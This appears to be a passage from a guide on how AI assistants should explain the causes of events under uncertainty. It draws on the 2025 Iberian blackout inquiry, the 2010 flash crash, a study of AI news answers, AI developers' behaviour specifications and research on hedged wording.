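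On 3 October, a European expert panel set up by the grid operators' association ENTSO-E published a 262-page factual report. It gave a detailed sequence of events but no root causes, as Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains. The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada disconnected and the grid lost 355 megawatts. About 20 seconds later it lost another 725 megawatts near Badajoz, then about 930 across several provinces. So even the account of the sequence had changed since April, when Red Eléctrica described only two losses.

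The panel knew that high voltage had set off the transformer's protection, but it didn't know why the Badajoz plants had disconnected, or why most of the later ones had. The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts, well under the Spanish limit of 435. This is only weak evidence for Red Eléctrica's complaint that plants disconnected too early, because the protection was on the plants' side of the transformer, where the voltage may have been outside its normal range.

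The final report came out on 20 March 2026. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the blackout resulted from "a combination of many interacting factors". Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises them:

- Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When large plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts just before the collapse, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose.
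- Several large conventional plants met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time.
- Operators had to switch on shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. The panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), show that only about 58% of this capacity was connected at 12.32.
- Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the rules let some plants disconnect above the same figure. Some plants had set their protection even lower.

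So Red Eléctrica was partly right about the plants, but the panel also found weaknesses in the grid's own equipment and in the rules. The panel could run a but-for test, which nobody can do for the First World War, and its simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

| Early explanation | What investigators found | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No evidence of one | June 2025 |
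| Rare atmospheric phenomenon | REN never made the claim, and the panel explained the collapse by voltage control | April 2025, March 2026 |
| Too little inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines | Much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe | March 2026 |
| Too much wind and solar power | The way these plants handled voltage contributed | March 2026 |

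An assistant should take the most care when explaining the role of wind and solar power. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy, and that the government and some experts rejected those doubts. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also denies that too much renewable energy was the cause. Wind and solar output that day was typical for spring, so its level can't explain why the grid failed on 28 April rather than a few days earlier. But wind and solar plants did make the voltage less stable. They could have helped to control it, as UKERC notes, but the rules didn't require them to. An assistant therefore shouldn't say that renewables caused the blackout or that they had nothing to do with it.

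WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that, even in its final report, it couldn't explain some disconnections because the plants' owners said they had no fault recordings. The panel also warned that its list of disconnections might be incomplete.

### How accident investigators write their findings

The European panel first established what happened, then explained why. Aircraft accident investigators have long worked this way. Under international rules, their final reports put factual information first, followed by analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. Their investigations aim to prevent other accidents, not to assign blame. The panel likewise left liability to the national authorities.

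The US National Transportation Safety Board separates the "probable cause" of an accident from contributing factors. In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Early reports focused on ice on the wings. A year later the board concluded that ice had only slightly affected the plane and hadn't stopped the crew from controlling it. The board said the probable cause was the captain's wrong response to a warning that the plane was close to stalling. The contributing factors included the crew's failure to watch their speed, their unrelated conversation during the approach, and the airline's poor procedures for choosing speeds in icy conditions.

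The board's choice of a probable cause is partly a judgement about which cause to emphasise, and readers can easily take it as a verdict on one person. Australia's Transport Safety Bureau avoids the term and lists only contributing factors, which are those without which the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. Listing contributing factors works better for an event like the Iberian blackout, where the evidence doesn't support a single cause.

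In a few sentences, an assistant can follow the same order as these reports, giving the established events first and the causes second. Like the reports, it can also say what investigators have ruled out, so that someone who has heard about ice or a cyberattack doesn't wonder whether the assistant forgot that possibility.

### One question at three dates

While an investigation is open, an answer should say how recent its evidence is and who is making each disputed claim. It should keep the known sequence apart from the suspected causes and, if possible, say what finding would change the explanation. On the evening of 28 April 2025, a good answer to "Why did the power go out in Spain and Portugal?" would have been:

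> Nobody knows yet. Spain's prime minister said this evening that 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60% of what the country was using, dropped off the grid within five seconds at 12.33 p.m. Engineers are still working out why. Some outlets say Portugal's grid operator has blamed unusual weather, but on its own website the operator says only that it is analysing possible causes. Some people also claim there was a cyberattack, which the government has neither confirmed nor ruled out. Records of which plants disconnected first, and why, should narrow down the cause.

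Six months later, the assistant could have explained much more:

> As of late October 2025, investigators have established how the grid collapsed but not all the reasons. High voltage made power plants in Spain disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher and made more plants disconnect. The Spanish government says the grid didn't have enough voltage control. It says the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, may have scheduled too few plants to control the voltage, or the plants may not have controlled it as they were supposed to. Red Eléctrica blames the plants. Government investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack. A European panel will report on the causes in early 2026. Evidence on whether plants disconnected too early would help show who is right.

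After the final report, the answer can be shorter:

> Spain's grid failed to control a rapid rise in voltage on 28 April 2025. Power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage higher until the whole system collapsed. A European expert panel concluded in March 2026 that the blackout had several causes. Spanish rules didn't require wind and solar plants to respond to voltage changes, some conventional plants did less to control voltage than they should have, and operators had to switch important equipment by hand. The panel couldn't find out why some of the plants disconnected.

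The October answer, though accurate at the time, would be out of date by the following April. An assistant that learned about the blackout from older text should search for a newer report before answering. If it can't search, it should give the date of its information and mention that the panel's final report was due in early 2026.

### The flash crash of May 2010

An official report doesn't always end disagreement about why an event happened. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%.

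The two main US market regulators published their joint report on 30 September 2010. According to the report, markets were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began using a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

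In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders you intend to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The authorities also said his large sell orders had contributed to the crash, though the 2010 report hadn't mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and many people now think of him as the man who caused the flash crash.

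The guilty plea is good evidence that Sarao broke the law but much weaker evidence that he caused the crash. He switched off his spoofing program at about 2.40 p.m., roughly five minutes before prices hit their low. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, examines the orders in detail and concludes that his spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash. It gives more weight to the large sale and the state of the market that day.

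*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared trading on 6 May with the three previous days and found that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Their trading is therefore a poor explanation of why the crash happened that day, but it could still be a background condition that made the crash worse.

If a user asks about the flash crash today, an assistant should call the large sale the most likely trigger and describe Sarao's role as disputed. Criminal charges show what prosecutors believe and sometimes bring new evidence, but the charges alone don't replace the earlier explanation.

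### How AI assistants handled the news in 2025

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union, is one of the largest tests of how assistants handle current events. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether they separated opinion from fact or added opinions.

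Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, mainly because it so often gave no usable source or credited the wrong one.

These figures partly reflect how the broadcasters ran the test. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters it hadn't cited. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, and stricter marking at some of them may explain part of that gap.

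Leaving sourcing aside, 46% of the assistants' answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" had significant problems, compared with 16% for "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?" Both questions ask for a cause, but the first involves a long timeline and many people and groups, while the astronauts' spacecraft had simply malfunctioned. There were also significant problems in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had changed repeatedly.

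Some of these errors occurred because assistants combined articles from different dates as if they described the same moment. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. In another answer, it misleadingly implied that Elon Musk had left his government post because of the argument over whether he had given a Nazi salute.

Leaving out a number could also change a causal claim. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. Researchers had studied only 29 of the 219 in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The 11% figure counts the other 190 events, which nobody had investigated, as unaffected by climate change.

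The assistants also rarely declined to answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. The journalists found that the assistants too rarely said "nobody knows yet", which is different from refusing. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini gave an explanation when it should have set out the limits of what was known.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. All four companies have released newer models since, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to how often assistants make these mistakes now.

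## Choosing between one explanation, several, and "not known"

After weighing the possible causes of an event, an assistant has to decide how many to include in its answer. Suppose it thinks that a fallen branch probably caused a power cut but that a substation fault might have. It can name the branch, describe both possibilities, or say that the cause isn't known. Any of these can be the most honest answer or a misleading one.

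### The case for each kind of answer

A single account is the easiest to understand and use. A resident who learns that a branch brought down the line can ask the council to trim the trees, but a list of five possible causes gives them nothing to do. If the evidence for the branch is strong, presenting it as one of several possibilities also misleads the resident into thinking engineers are less sure than they are. After the investigation of the 2009 Colgan Air crash, for example, an answer that offered ice and the captain's mistake as two possible causes would have hidden what investigators had found.

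A single explanation can sound just as convincing when it is wrong, and people tend to keep believing wrong explanations even after they are corrected. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants read that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, then later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so less often if they also learned of another possible cause, arson.

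This is a good reason to want strong evidence before naming one cause. But when the evidence is strong, not naming the cause also leaves people with a less accurate belief than they could have had. The warehouse experiment supports giving a well-founded explanation, because offering another cause displaced the false one better than a correction alone did.

Setting out rival explanations shows people what the evidence doesn't settle. They can then add what they know themselves, such as a loud bang from the substation just before the lights went out. It also limits the damage if the assistant is wrong. Suppose a million people ask an assistant about the same event, and the explanation it rates most likely has a 50% chance of being right. If it gives only that explanation, there is a 50% chance that it misleads all of them in the same way. If they asked their friends or read different newspapers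 instead, they would also make many mistakes, but they would hear more than one explanation and could compare them.

A list of rival explanations can easily create false balance, though. Two explanations with a paragraph each look about equally likely, even if the assistant thinks one is 85% likely and the other 10%. Using "may have" for both has the same effect. A list can also leave the hardest part, judging between the explanations, to someone with less time and information than the assistant, or let the assistant avoid taking a position.

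To prevent this, the assistant should say which explanation is most likely and why: "A fallen branch is the most likely cause, because repair crews found one on the line. A fault at the substation would also explain why the whole district went dark, but the company's logs don't show one." Length alone doesn't reliably show how likely an explanation is, since an unfamiliar cause may take three sentences to explain and a familiar one only a few words. An explanation that the evidence contradicts doesn't count as a rival, but if the user has probably heard it, the assistant can mention it and say that it is wrong, as with the claim that the American Civil War had little to do with slavery.

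Saying "not known" prevents false beliefs when nobody has established the cause. People who read on the evening of the Iberian power cut that engineers were still looking for the cause did not later have to unlearn a story about rare atmospheric phenomena. But someone who gets no explanation from an assistant may accept one from a worse source. "Nobody knows" can also be false, because it is a claim about everyone who has studied the event, and an assistant that found nothing in one search knows only that its search failed.

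When a cause isn't known, the assistant should say whether investigators haven't found it yet, the evidence is permanently lost, or the assistant couldn't find an answer itself. If it also says what people have established or ruled out, for example in an open investigation, the user can check new rumours against those findings.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The latest version, released on 29 October 2026, has five core values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that models should be truthful about their uncertainty and approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. They shouldn't assume that a user wants one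 side of the story, or tell people what they seem to want to hear, as Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) also reports.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions that assume a cause, such as "Why did wars with Turkey ruin Poland?"

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the previous one in both philosophy and practice, so the version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier is still worth reading for its detail, though some of the wording has changed. There, OpenAI told models to give the strongest arguments for each significant view and to allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there was no valid opposing view, models were to answer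 plainly, without "false neutrality". OpenAI counted it as lying by omission if a model deliberately withheld information that would materially change a user's understanding. The user's phrasing was also not to change the facts in an answer, so "Surely it was sabotage?" should get the same account of a power cut as "What happened?"

The 2025 version also advised models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm. It ranked the possible results from best to worst:

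1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's document for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. They want Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. Claude should generally avoid deliberately vague answers, but it may openly decline to answer. It should give balanced information on contested questions, without false balance, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. They also point out that Claude talks to an enormous number of people and that copies of a model tend to repeat the same mistakes because they have the same weights (the numbers that training sets).

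Anthropic and OpenAI mostly want the same behaviour but try to get it in different ways. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. OpenAI relies more on stated principles and worked examples. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the latest version, also stressed good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover, which sounds like a move towards Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thinks that, if anything, the gap has widened, because OpenAI's principles are still rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. For a question about causes, a tester has something definite to check in OpenAI's ranking, while Anthropic's approach leaves more room for cases that nobody wrote down. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't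 always behave as the documents describe.

Neither approach settles some of the hardest questions about causes, such as how to treat an explanation that most people believe but the evidence hardly supports. Weighing it by "acceptance and evidential support" could justify giving it half the answer or a single clause. The assistant should use the evidence to decide how likely to make an explanation sound, and use acceptance only to decide whether to mention it.

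Another question is how sure a model should be before it names a cause. OpenAI ranks the possible results but doesn't say how much worse one is than another. A model that is 60% sure of a cause should name it if a wrong answer is only slightly worse than no answer, but not if it is much worse. Anthropic leaves this to Claude's judgement.

The ranking also treats an answer as either right or wrong, but a causal claim can be true and still mislead. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks for American SAT scores by ethnicity and parents' education. The recommended answer gives the scores and adds a sentence that attributes the gaps to "a complex interplay of underlying factors", such as families' social and economic position and the schooling open to them. The user hadn't asked for causes, so this may be enough. If the next question were "Why do the scores differ?", the same sentence would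 be a poor answer. It is probably true, but it leaves out how much each factor matters and how anyone knows.

The 2025 Spec also listed historical counterfactuals among the questions that nobody can answer definitively. Every causal claim about a past event implies a counterfactual, but some of these counterfactuals, such as the one about the lightning and the forest fire, are hardly in doubt. A model that hedged every causal claim would be too cautious about well-supported claims, and its readers couldn't tell which claims were uncertain.

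### How sure is sure enough

Assigning points to each kind of answer can fill the gap in OpenAI's ranking. Suppose a right single answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −3, and "not settled" scores 0, with or without a list of candidates. If the named cause has probability *p* of being right, the average score for naming it is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. This is better than "not settled" only if *p* is more than 75%. At exactly 75%, there are on average three right answers for every wrong one, so the points cancel.

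The assistant can apply this to three power cuts. In each one, assume that exactly one of the candidates is the cause.

| Chances of the candidate causes | Average score for naming the likeliest | Best form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, 10%, 5% | 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.4 | One explanation |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 | Several, with the likeliest first |
| 25% each for four causes | 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −2 | Not known |

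In the first case, an assistant that answered a hundred such questions would be right 85 times and wrong 15 times, for a total of 40 points. It should name the most likely cause without presenting it as certain.

In the second case, one explanation is ahead but is as likely to be false as true. The arithmetic rules out giving it alone. Listing the candidates and saying "not known" both score 0, so the arithmetic doesn't favour either. A list is better here because the evidence favours some candidates over others, and "not known" would leave that out.

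In the third case, nothing distinguishes the four explanations, so the assistant should start by saying that the cause isn't known. It can still name them briefly if that would help. It should also say why they are equally likely. Investigators may have looked hard and found that the evidence fits all four equally well, or nobody may have looked yet. The probabilities are the same either way, but if nobody has looked, the answer could soon change.

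When no specific cause is likely enough to state, an assistant can often make a broader claim that is better supported and still more useful than "not settled". Suppose the three candidates in the second case are a worn cable at 50%, an overloaded transformer at 30% and sabotage at 20%. "Equipment failed" covers the first two, so it has an 80% chance of being right. If this broader answer is half as useful when right and half as harmful when wrong, the threshold is still 75%, so the assistant can give it. It can say, "Equipment probably failed, most likely a cable or a transformer, though the company hasn't ruled out sabotage."

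The assistant should give the most specific explanation that meets the threshold. If no useful explanation meets it, the assistant should describe the candidates from most to least likely if the evidence supports a ranking, and say "not known" if it doesn't.

This only works if the assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. If it is right only 70% of the time when it thinks it has an 85% chance, naming a cause will score −0.2 on average instead of 0.4. The penalty of −3 is also chosen rather than measured. The warehouse-fire experiment suggests that wrong explanations are hard to undo, which is a reason to make the penalty larger than the reward, but it can't show how much larger.

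### Stakes, purpose and length

A wrong answer doesn't always do the same harm. If it costs *c* points instead of 3, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*):

| Cost of a wrong answer | Name one cause only above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

Someone who asks out of curiosity why a football match started late loses very little if the answer is wrong, so an explanation with just over a 50% chance of being right may be enough. A company about to replace every transformer of a certain type needs much better evidence, and even an 85% chance would be too low.

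The harm from a wrong answer can also depend on which cause the assistant names. Wrongly blaming a fallen branch hurts nobody, but wrongly blaming a sacked employee for sabotage could ruin an innocent person's life. At 85% confidence, the assistant could name the branch but should not name the employee. If investigators have publicly said they suspect sabotage, the assistant could report that without mentioning the employee.

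The user's purpose matters as much as the stakes. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider both what a user wants from a request and the goal behind it. A student writing an essay on a disputed war wants the rival explanations. If a good list of them is worth half a point to the student, naming one cause is better only when the assistant is more than 87.5% confident in it, so even the 85% explanation should come with its rivals. A shopkeeper making an insurance claim may need to know only whether the storm caused the power cut. If every plausible explanation starts with the storm, the assistant can give a firm answer and leave out the rest of the explanation.

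An engineer trying to restore the power needs to know where to look first. "Check the cable, then the transformer" is good advice even if the cable has only a 50% chance of being at fault, because a wrong guess wastes only the time spent on one inspection, and the next inspection may find the fault. An assistant that gives this advice is recommending an action, not claiming to know the cause.

A request for one sentence shouldn't change how sure the assistant sounds. The evidence is the same, and all three kinds of answer fit in a sentence:

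> A fallen branch probably cut the power.

> The cause isn't settled, but a worn cable is the likeliest, followed by an overloaded transformer.

> Nobody knows yet what cut the power.

When space is short, the assistant should first cut background, dates and minor candidate causes. Cutting "probably" or "isn't settled" saves only a word or two and makes the answer overstate what is known about the cause. If the cause isn't known and a user demands a one-word answer, the assistant can say "Unknown".

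A user who says "Just give me your best guess" has accepted a higher risk of error, so the assistant can name the cable, at 50%, as long as it calls this a guess. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes an example in which a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model plays along by flipping an imaginary coin. That may be fine for a debate, but choosing a cause at random would make poor use of the evidence. Picking among the three candidates in proportion to their chances would be right only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for always naming the cable. If there are four causes at 25% each, the assistant should say that it has no best guess.

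### Causes that worked together

The threshold applies to competing explanations, but many causes don't compete. For the flood that needed both a high tide and heavy rain, the assistant should give both causes in one explanation: "Heavy rain came on top of a high tide, and together they pushed the river over the wall." Saying "some people blame the tide and others the rain" would describe a disagreement that doesn't exist.

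To tell whether two possible causes are compatible or competing explanations, an assistant can ask whether evidence for one makes the other less likely. If crews investigating a power outage find a worn cable that snapped, an overloaded transformer becomes a less likely explanation, so the two compete. Evidence that a high tide contributed to a flood doesn't make rain any less likely to have contributed too, so those causes are compatible. Causes that explain different parts of an event are also usually compatible, such as the trigger of a fire and the drought that let it spread.

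An account that joins several causes needs as much evidence as any other, and each extra cause makes the whole account less likely to be true. If an account has three independent parts, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 73%. The whole account then falls just short of the 75% threshold, although each part is well above it.

The assistant can keep such an account by treating its weak parts separately. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the tide contributed to the flood, a 95% chance that the rain did, and a 60% chance that a blocked drain made it worse. The chance that all three are true is 56%, but the chance that the tide and rain both contributed is 93%. The assistant should give the tide and rain as causes, then add that a blocked drain may have made the flood worse.

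A good answer often combines several causes into one explanation and also reports a dispute about part of it. Six months after the Iberian power cut, a good answer needed one account of the collapse, followed by two views of who should have prevented it. Listing "high voltage", "disconnecting plants" and "poor planning" as three rival theories would have hidden how much investigators already agreed on. Giving only one confident account would have meant taking a side on who was to blame.

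## Wording confidence so that readers take it as meant

An assistant that thinks a fallen branch probably cut the power has to leave the reader believing this with the same amount of doubt. Readers disagree about what "probably" means, and they also judge an answer by its length, its sources and how neat its story is. Researchers have measured these effects, but nearly always with questions that have one right answer, such as trivia or medical facts.

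### What "likely" means to different readers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in their office, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

American intelligence agencies now have a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), that ties such words to ranges. Its 2015 version uses these:

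| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates how likely something is from how good the evidence is, and tells analysts not to put both in one sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack is improbable or that the sources are poor.

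A scale like this helps only readers who know it. Wintle and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences that used the ICD 203 words. With no guidance, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66%. A link to the full table or a pop-up with the range made little difference. So an assistant can't rely on readers opening a key to learn what it means by "likely".

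Scales that assign probabilities to words also differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for anything above 66% and "very likely" for anything above 90%. An assistant that quotes "very likely" from a climate report should include the panel's range, because many readers will assume a lower probability.

Even a single reader takes a hedge to cover a wide range of confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed native speakers of seven languages 560 hedged answers and asked for the lowest and highest confidence each one could express. The two differed by an average of 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read weak hedges as more confident than most others did, and Japanese speakers read strong statements as less confident. Only seven to ten people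 judged each answer, and a language model had written the phrases separately in each language, so differences in the phrases may explain some of the variation between languages. Still, an assistant that translates its account of a war shouldn't assume that the dictionary equivalent of "probably" conveys the same confidence.

Models also have trouble putting confidence into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, most of them small, simulated predictions with probabilities from 5% to 95%. For each prediction, the models had to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually picked the same phrase for the same prediction, but they didn't reliably pick stronger phrases for higher probabilities, even when the prompt gave the key figures directly. A developer who wants consistent wording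 could give the assistant a fixed table that matches phrases to probabilities.

The phrase "the most likely cause" may make readers more confident than the evidence warrants. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an AI answer, depending on its opening phrase. They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "It's most likely it's" 84% and "I'm sure it's" 88%. The figures go up in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But people treated "most likely" almost like "sure". In a causal answer, "the most likely cause" often means only that one candidate is more likely than any other. If a worn cable has a 50% chance of being the cause and the next candidate has 30%, "the most likely cause is a worn cable" is true but may leave readers far more than 50% sure. "A worn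 cable is the most likely of three possible causes, at about even odds" is safer.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Research on human advisers suggests that how an adviser expresses doubt matters more than the doubt itself. This is relevant to any company worried that people will abandon an assistant that admits doubt. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another.

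The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people didn't like it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". But when participants had to choose between two advisers, most leaned towards the one who included uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that in all but one of their studies, people were at least somewhat more inclined to choose an adviser's numerical forecast over their own if the adviser's forecast came with a confidence interval.

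Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) compared expressing uncertainty in numbers with expressing it in words. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as a change in unemployment. Some saw a numerical range around the figure, and others read only that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Both groups recognised that the figure was uncertain. Trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, mostly among those who read about the uncertainty in words.

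One possible reason is that a range shows how far off the estimate could be, while "could be higher or lower" leaves readers to imagine it. A causal answer can often limit the uncertainty without numbers. For example, "the cause was either the cable or the transformer" rules out all other causes, which "the cause is uncertain" does not.

The grammatical subject seems to matter as well. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) states its finding in its title. “It is certain” sounds like a report on the world rather than on the speaker. This is a reason for an assistant to use “it is certain that” sparingly, since the phrase adds credibility without adding evidence.

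All this research on advice measures whether people like, trust or follow an adviser. An assistant that may be wrong should instead aim for people to rely on its right answers and question its wrong ones. Several experiments on AI have measured whether people do this.

### Hedges in AI answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four, and a fourth group had no AI. One of the AI groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could search the internet.

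| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges clearly improved people's answers compared with no hedges. The improvement from impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could have been too, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better. However, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

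The hedges in this experiment carried no information, because the researchers added them to right and wrong answers alike. An impersonal hedge raised the share of people who answered correctly from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. The hedges helped overall because people were trusting a system that was wrong half the time. With a system that is usually right, the same hedges could easily do more harm than good.

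The wording also affected why people thought the AI was unsure. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the sources conflicted. For a causal question, an assistant should use the first person if its own search failed and the impersonal form if investigators haven't found the cause.

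Hedges should be more useful when they reflect the model's own confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. Three older models answered multiple-choice and trivia questions, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer. Participants saw only the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

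The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than readers' estimates did. Given one of each, a model's probability was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for readers' estimates and 50% for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the explanations varied in length. People believed answers more when they sounded surer or had longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the hedge matched the model's confidence. In these cases, readers estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and were better at telling right answers from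 wrong ones. This was simulated from existing responses, and no assistant that hedged this way was tested, but it is good evidence that hedges inform people when they match the model's confidence.

A causal answer is itself an explanation, so it affects readers as explanations do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how strong that effect is. The study's 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

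| What the answer included | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. People often agreed with wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The sources were real and relevant, and fake or irrelevant ones might have done harm.

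Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three explanations had this flaw, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that figures and dates give readers a chance to catch mistakes. For example, a reader can spot the error in "Shares fell on rate fears at 10 a.m., after the 2 p.m. announcement" but would miss it in "shares fell on rate fears."

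A source helps with a causal claim only if it supports the causal part, so an assistant should link to an investigation of the cause or say that the causal connection is its own inference.

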